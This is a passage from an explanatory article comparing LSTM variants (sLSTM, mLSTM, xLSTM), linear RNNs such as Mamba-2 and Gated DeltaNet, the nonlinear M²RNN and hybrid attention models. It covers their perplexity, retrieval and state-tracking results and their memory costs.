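c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t z_t, \qquad n_t = f_t\,n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\,\frac{c_t}{n_t},
$$

where $z_t$ is the candidate. The extra number $n_t$ adds up the gates in the same way as $c_t$ adds up the gated candidates, so $c_t/n_t$ is a weighted average of every candidate so far.

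Suppose an sLSTM's forget gate stays at 1 while its input gate takes the values $e^2$, $e^0$ and $e^5$ over three steps. After two steps, the first candidate has 88% of the weight. After the third, the newest candidate has 95%, so it largely replaces the old value even though the forget gate never closed. A softmax would give the same weights to scores of 2, 0 and 5. However, the sLSTM has to set each score when the token arrives, whereas attention computes new scores for every later query.

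### A memory with more room

The second new cell, the mLSTM, stores a matrix $C_t$ instead of a list of numbers. Each token produces a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$, as in a Transformer, and the cell computes

$$
C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad n_t = f_t\,n_{t-1} + i_t k_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \frac{C_t q_t}{\max(|n_t^{\top} q_t|,\,1)} .
$$

When keys and values have $d$ entries each, the mLSTM's state matrix has $d^2$ entries. These entries are not weights, so the mLSTM can enlarge its state by adding far fewer weights than an LSTM would need.

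With both gates at 1, multiplying the matrix by a query gives

$$
C_t q_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s\,(k_s^{\top} q_t),
$$

which is attention without the softmax. Researchers therefore call this kind of memory linear attention. Without a softmax, the memory can't pick out the best match and ignore the rest. Suppose it stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and the value 20 under the key (0.6, 0.8). A query of (1, 0) returns 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 22 before normalisation. Keys at right angles would avoid the interference, but there is room for only $d$ of them.

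The two cells also update their states differently. In the sLSTM, the gates and the candidate depend on the previous output, so the update is nonlinear and must run token by token. In the mLSTM, they depend only on the current input. This makes the update linear and lets the mLSTM train in parallel, but it also means the cell cannot track state. Pöppel and colleagues tested two-block models on parity, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The LSTM and the sLSTM scored 1.0, the mLSTM 0.04 and Llama, a standard Transformer design, 0.03.

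### Which changes lowered the perplexity?

Pöppel and colleagues turned a deep LSTM into an xLSTM step by step, training each version on 15 billion tokens. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-layer LSTM | 608 | 2,418 |
| Residual connections and normalisation added | 506 | 35.5 |
| Feed-forward layers added | 506 | 26.0 |
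| Exponential gating added (all sLSTM) | 427 | 17.7 |
| Matrix memory in seven of every eight blocks (mLSTM) | 408 | 13.5 |
| Llama, for comparison | 407 | 14.3 |

A perplexity of 2,418 means that training had essentially failed. The first two changes lowered it to 26 by adding components that Transformers also have and that don't enlarge the memory. Comparisons between Transformers and older deep LSTMs therefore partly measure the effect of these components.

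The last step also removed the nonlinear link from most of the blocks, so its effect can't be credited to memory size alone. The link was not what kept perplexity low, since a model with only mLSTM blocks scored 13.43, slightly better than the mixture's 13.48. The order was the same at 1.3 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, where the all-mLSTM model reached 8.89, the mixture 9.00 and Llama 9.44. So the mLSTM cell predicts text better than the sLSTM cell, even though it fails at parity.

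The exponential gate also seems to matter much less once the memory is a matrix. Pöppel and colleagues trained an mLSTM whose input gate was always 1 and whose forget gates were fixed at values between about 0.95 and 0.998, regardless of the text. Its perplexity was 13.95, half a point worse than with learned gates but still better than Llama's. Being unable to overwrite its small memory may have held the LSTM back, but a larger memory doesn't need to be overwritten as often.

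### Lower loss at equal compute

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* extends the comparison over a far wider range, with 672 training runs, 380 of xLSTMs and 292 of Llama-2-style Transformers. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. At every compute budget, from about $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues had found the reverse for small, one-layer LSTMs.

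The xLSTMs in this study consisted entirely of mLSTM and feed-forward layers, so they are linear RNNs, and their success is not evidence for the LSTM's original update. They outperformed Transformers largely because they need less compute. At the best model size for each compute budget, the losses of both architectures fell close to a single curve when plotted against the number of parameters. The xLSTM's recurrent update takes less compute than attention, so the same budget allows a larger model. This benefit grows with the length of the text, because the compute attention needs grows with the square of the length. Most of the runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, 64 times as long as those Gundlach and colleagues used.

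The size of the xLSTM's lead is uncertain. Three of the five researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and they trained both architectures with a recipe designed for their own 7-billion-parameter model. The Transformer used dense multi-head attention, in which every head has its own keys and values. Many newer Transformers share keys and values between heads, which shrinks the cache and would narrow the xLSTM's lead in generation speed. The study also measured only loss and speed, not retrieval, where Jelassi and colleagues had found that recurrent models with good perplexity did badly.

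### Good scores, unreliable retrieval

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested retrieval in three other linear RNNs and tuned the learning rate of every model, including the Transformers. The study covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on at least a trillion tokens. All three linear RNNs keep a matrix memory:

- Gated linear attention lets the old matrix decay and adds $v_t k_t^{\top}$, much as the mLSTM does.
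- Mamba-2 also decays and adds, but with a single decay rate for each head's whole matrix.
- Gated DeltaNet first looks up what the memory already returns for the new key and writes only the difference. If the memory returns 5 for a key and the new value is 7, plain addition would leave 12, while a full-strength correction leaves 7.

At 8 billion parameters, the linear RNNs averaged 67.3% to 68.0% on 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense, slightly above the Transformer's 66.9%. On tests that mostly ask about a passage in the prompt, the Transformer did better, with 64.7% compared with about 61% for each linear RNN.

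Allen-Zhu then gave the models a few short statements about people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. With only 500 tokens of unrelated text, every linear RNN did worse than the Transformers of the same size. The linear RNNs had trained on sequences at least as long as the Transformers' and up to four times longer, so a lack of training on long texts does not explain the gap.

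Limited memory doesn't explain it either. Each layer's state in the 8-billion-parameter linear RNNs holds about a million numbers, while 500 tokens amount to at most 10,000 bits, at 20 bits per token. The lower bounds on state size apply to much longer texts. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that linear RNNs can learn to recall information from their input, but much more slowly than Transformers do.

The same study suggests that some apparent improvements in memory are only better access to the last few tokens. Allen-Zhu added small "Canon" layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. Gated DeltaNet had beaten gated linear attention by up to 1.1 points on the standard tests, but once both had these layers, they scored within 0.3 points of each other at every size and had nearly identical training losses. The Transformer improved too, from 66.9% to 67.7% at 8 billion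 parameters. ParaLSTM and most linear RNNs already contain a short convolution that does some of this mixing, while standard Transformers do not, so some of the gains attributed to recurrent memory in comparisons between them may come from the convolution.

### A large state with a nonlinear update

The mLSTM enlarged the state and removed the nonlinear link at the same time. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, separated the two changes by building a network with a matrix state and a nonlinear update:

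$$
Z_t = \tanh(H_{t-1}W + k_t v_t^{\top}), \qquad H_t = f_t H_{t-1} + (1-f_t)\,Z_t .
$$

Here $H_t$ is the matrix state, $W$ is a matrix of recurrent weights, and $f_t$ is the forget gate, which depends only on the current token. Mishra and colleagues argue that LSTMs and GRUs perform worse than linear RNNs because they have small states, not because their updates are nonlinear.

Their most direct evidence comes from models with about 410 million parameters each. They varied the key length and adjusted the number of heads to keep the parameter count the same. The table shows the results for value vectors with 16 entries. The two smaller state sizes follow from their formula.

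| Key length | Numbers in each layer's state | Perplexity on WikiText | Average score on six retrieval tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 21,500 | 24.24 | 19.8 |
| 32 | About 43,000 | 23.57 | 22.9 |
| 64 | 86,016 | 22.97 | 25.9 |

Each doubling of the state lowered perplexity by about 0.6 and raised the retrieval score by about three points. The architecture and the number of weights stayed the same, so this clearly supports the claim that state size matters.

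The claim that state size matters most has weaker support. Mishra and colleagues started with a simple recurrent network that had a memory of 1,360 numbers per layer and a perplexity of 33.45. Adding a matrix state alone made the memory 63 times as large and lowered perplexity to 26.41. Adding a forget gate alone lowered it to 26.95 without adding any memory. Using both lowered it to 22.97. However, the matrix state helped much more than the gate on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

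The next table compares larger models, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Each has 7 billion parameters, about 1.1 billion of which are active for any one token. FDA, one of the six retrieval tests, requires the model to find facts in US Food and Drug Administration documents. The last row is a hybrid in which one of every eight layers uses attention.

| Model | WikiText perplexity | FDA score | Average of six retrieval tests |
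|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 17.65 | 0.8 | 19.4 |
| GRU | 14.80 | 5.2 | 25.2 |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 27.6 | 37.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 33.0 | 41.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 | 32.4 | 42.2 |
| Transformer | 14.94 | 67.0 | 45.5 |
| Hybrid of M²RNN and attention | 13.00 | 78.0 | 55.6 |

M²RNN predicts text about as well as the linear RNNs, so an RNN with a nonlinear update can still reach low perplexity. Its state is one third the size of Gated DeltaNet's, which is another sign that performance doesn't depend only on state size.

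A small state harms retrieval much more than it harms perplexity. Mishra and colleagues report that networks with vector states trail linear RNNs by about 20 points on retrieval. That figure is right for the simple network, which trails by 17 to 23 points across the two model sizes, but too high for the GRU, which trails by 12 to 17. The GRU's perplexity is only about a point worse than the linear RNNs' and slightly better than the Transformer's.

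The Transformer may have been poorly tuned in this comparison. Every model used the same learning rate, and the Transformer scored only 22.1 on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a short passage, compared with 27.0 for the GRU and 41.7 for Mamba-2. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, where each model had its own learning rate, the Transformer was much closer to the linear RNNs in perplexity. But the Transformer still scored more than twice as high on FDA as any purely recurrent model, and if it was poorly tuned, that lead is even stronger evidence in its favor.

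Mishra and colleagues also tested state tracking by training small models to follow rearrangements of three objects. The training sequences had 128 updates, and the test sequences had up to 512. The GRU and M²RNN were at least 99.5% accurate throughout. Gated DeltaNet did not learn the task, even in a version modified to make it easier. Gated DeltaProduct, a more expressive relative, was nearly perfect up to 256 updates and then got worse. Tracking three objects is easier than tracking five, the case where the theoretical limit on Transformers applies. Still, the nonlinear networks kept the LSTM family's strength at state tracking, and M²RNN also predicted text well.

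### Why recent models keep a few attention layers

Each attention layer has its own key-value cache, which grows with the text, so replacing most of these layers with recurrent ones removes most of that growing memory. On November 30, 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced a family of small hybrid models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) reports that the models have four Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. For a text of 64,000 tokens, the largest model needs an estimated 1.55 GiB of memory, compared with 7.50 GiB for a model of the same size that uses attention in every layer. Only one layer in five uses attention, and one fifth of 7.50 is 1.50, so nearly all the remaining memory is the attention layers' cache and very little is recurrent state.

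Developers of hybrid models combine attention and recurrence in different proportions. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, describe the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H models, and *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) describes Falcon-H1.

| Model family | Recurrent part | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Olmicro | Gated DeltaNet | One layer in five |
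| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | One layer in four |
| Granite 4.0-H | Mamba-2 | Four layers out of 40 |
| Falcon-H1 | Mamba-2 | In every block, alongside the recurrent part |

The remaining attention layers are there for retrieval. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) notes that keeping more of them preserves a Transformer's retrieval and precise matching but uses more computation and memory. Wen and colleagues proved that a single attention layer is enough in theory if the model also writes a chain of thought.

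Zeng and colleagues examined what different layers of Qwen3.5-9B contribute. They gave the model a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. With only the first 19 of its 32 layers, the model did no better than guessing. Adding the twentieth, an attention layer, raised its accuracy two thirds of the way from guessing to the full model's level.

That attention layer fetches the answer, but the recurrent layers just before it determine which pair it looks up. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with the same list but different questions, then copied those recurrent layers' output at the last token from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Recurrent layers also prepare the words for matching. Disabling only the first one cut accuracy to 5% or less in every model tested, even though all the attention layers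 were intact.

If attention handles retrieval, the recurrent layers can have smaller states and specialise in other tasks, such as state tracking. Mishra and colleagues tested this by replacing one recurrent layer of a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with a nonlinear M²RNN layer, which slowed training by at most 6%. In a Gated DeltaNet hybrid, perplexity fell from 13.51 to 13.07, and the average score on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, rose from 23.1 to 30.4. In a Mamba-2 hybrid, perplexity barely changed and the LongBench score fell from 18.8 to 13.1, but with five M²RNN layers the score rose to 22.7. A nonlinear layer can therefore improve a hybrid, but the benefit depends on the layers around it.
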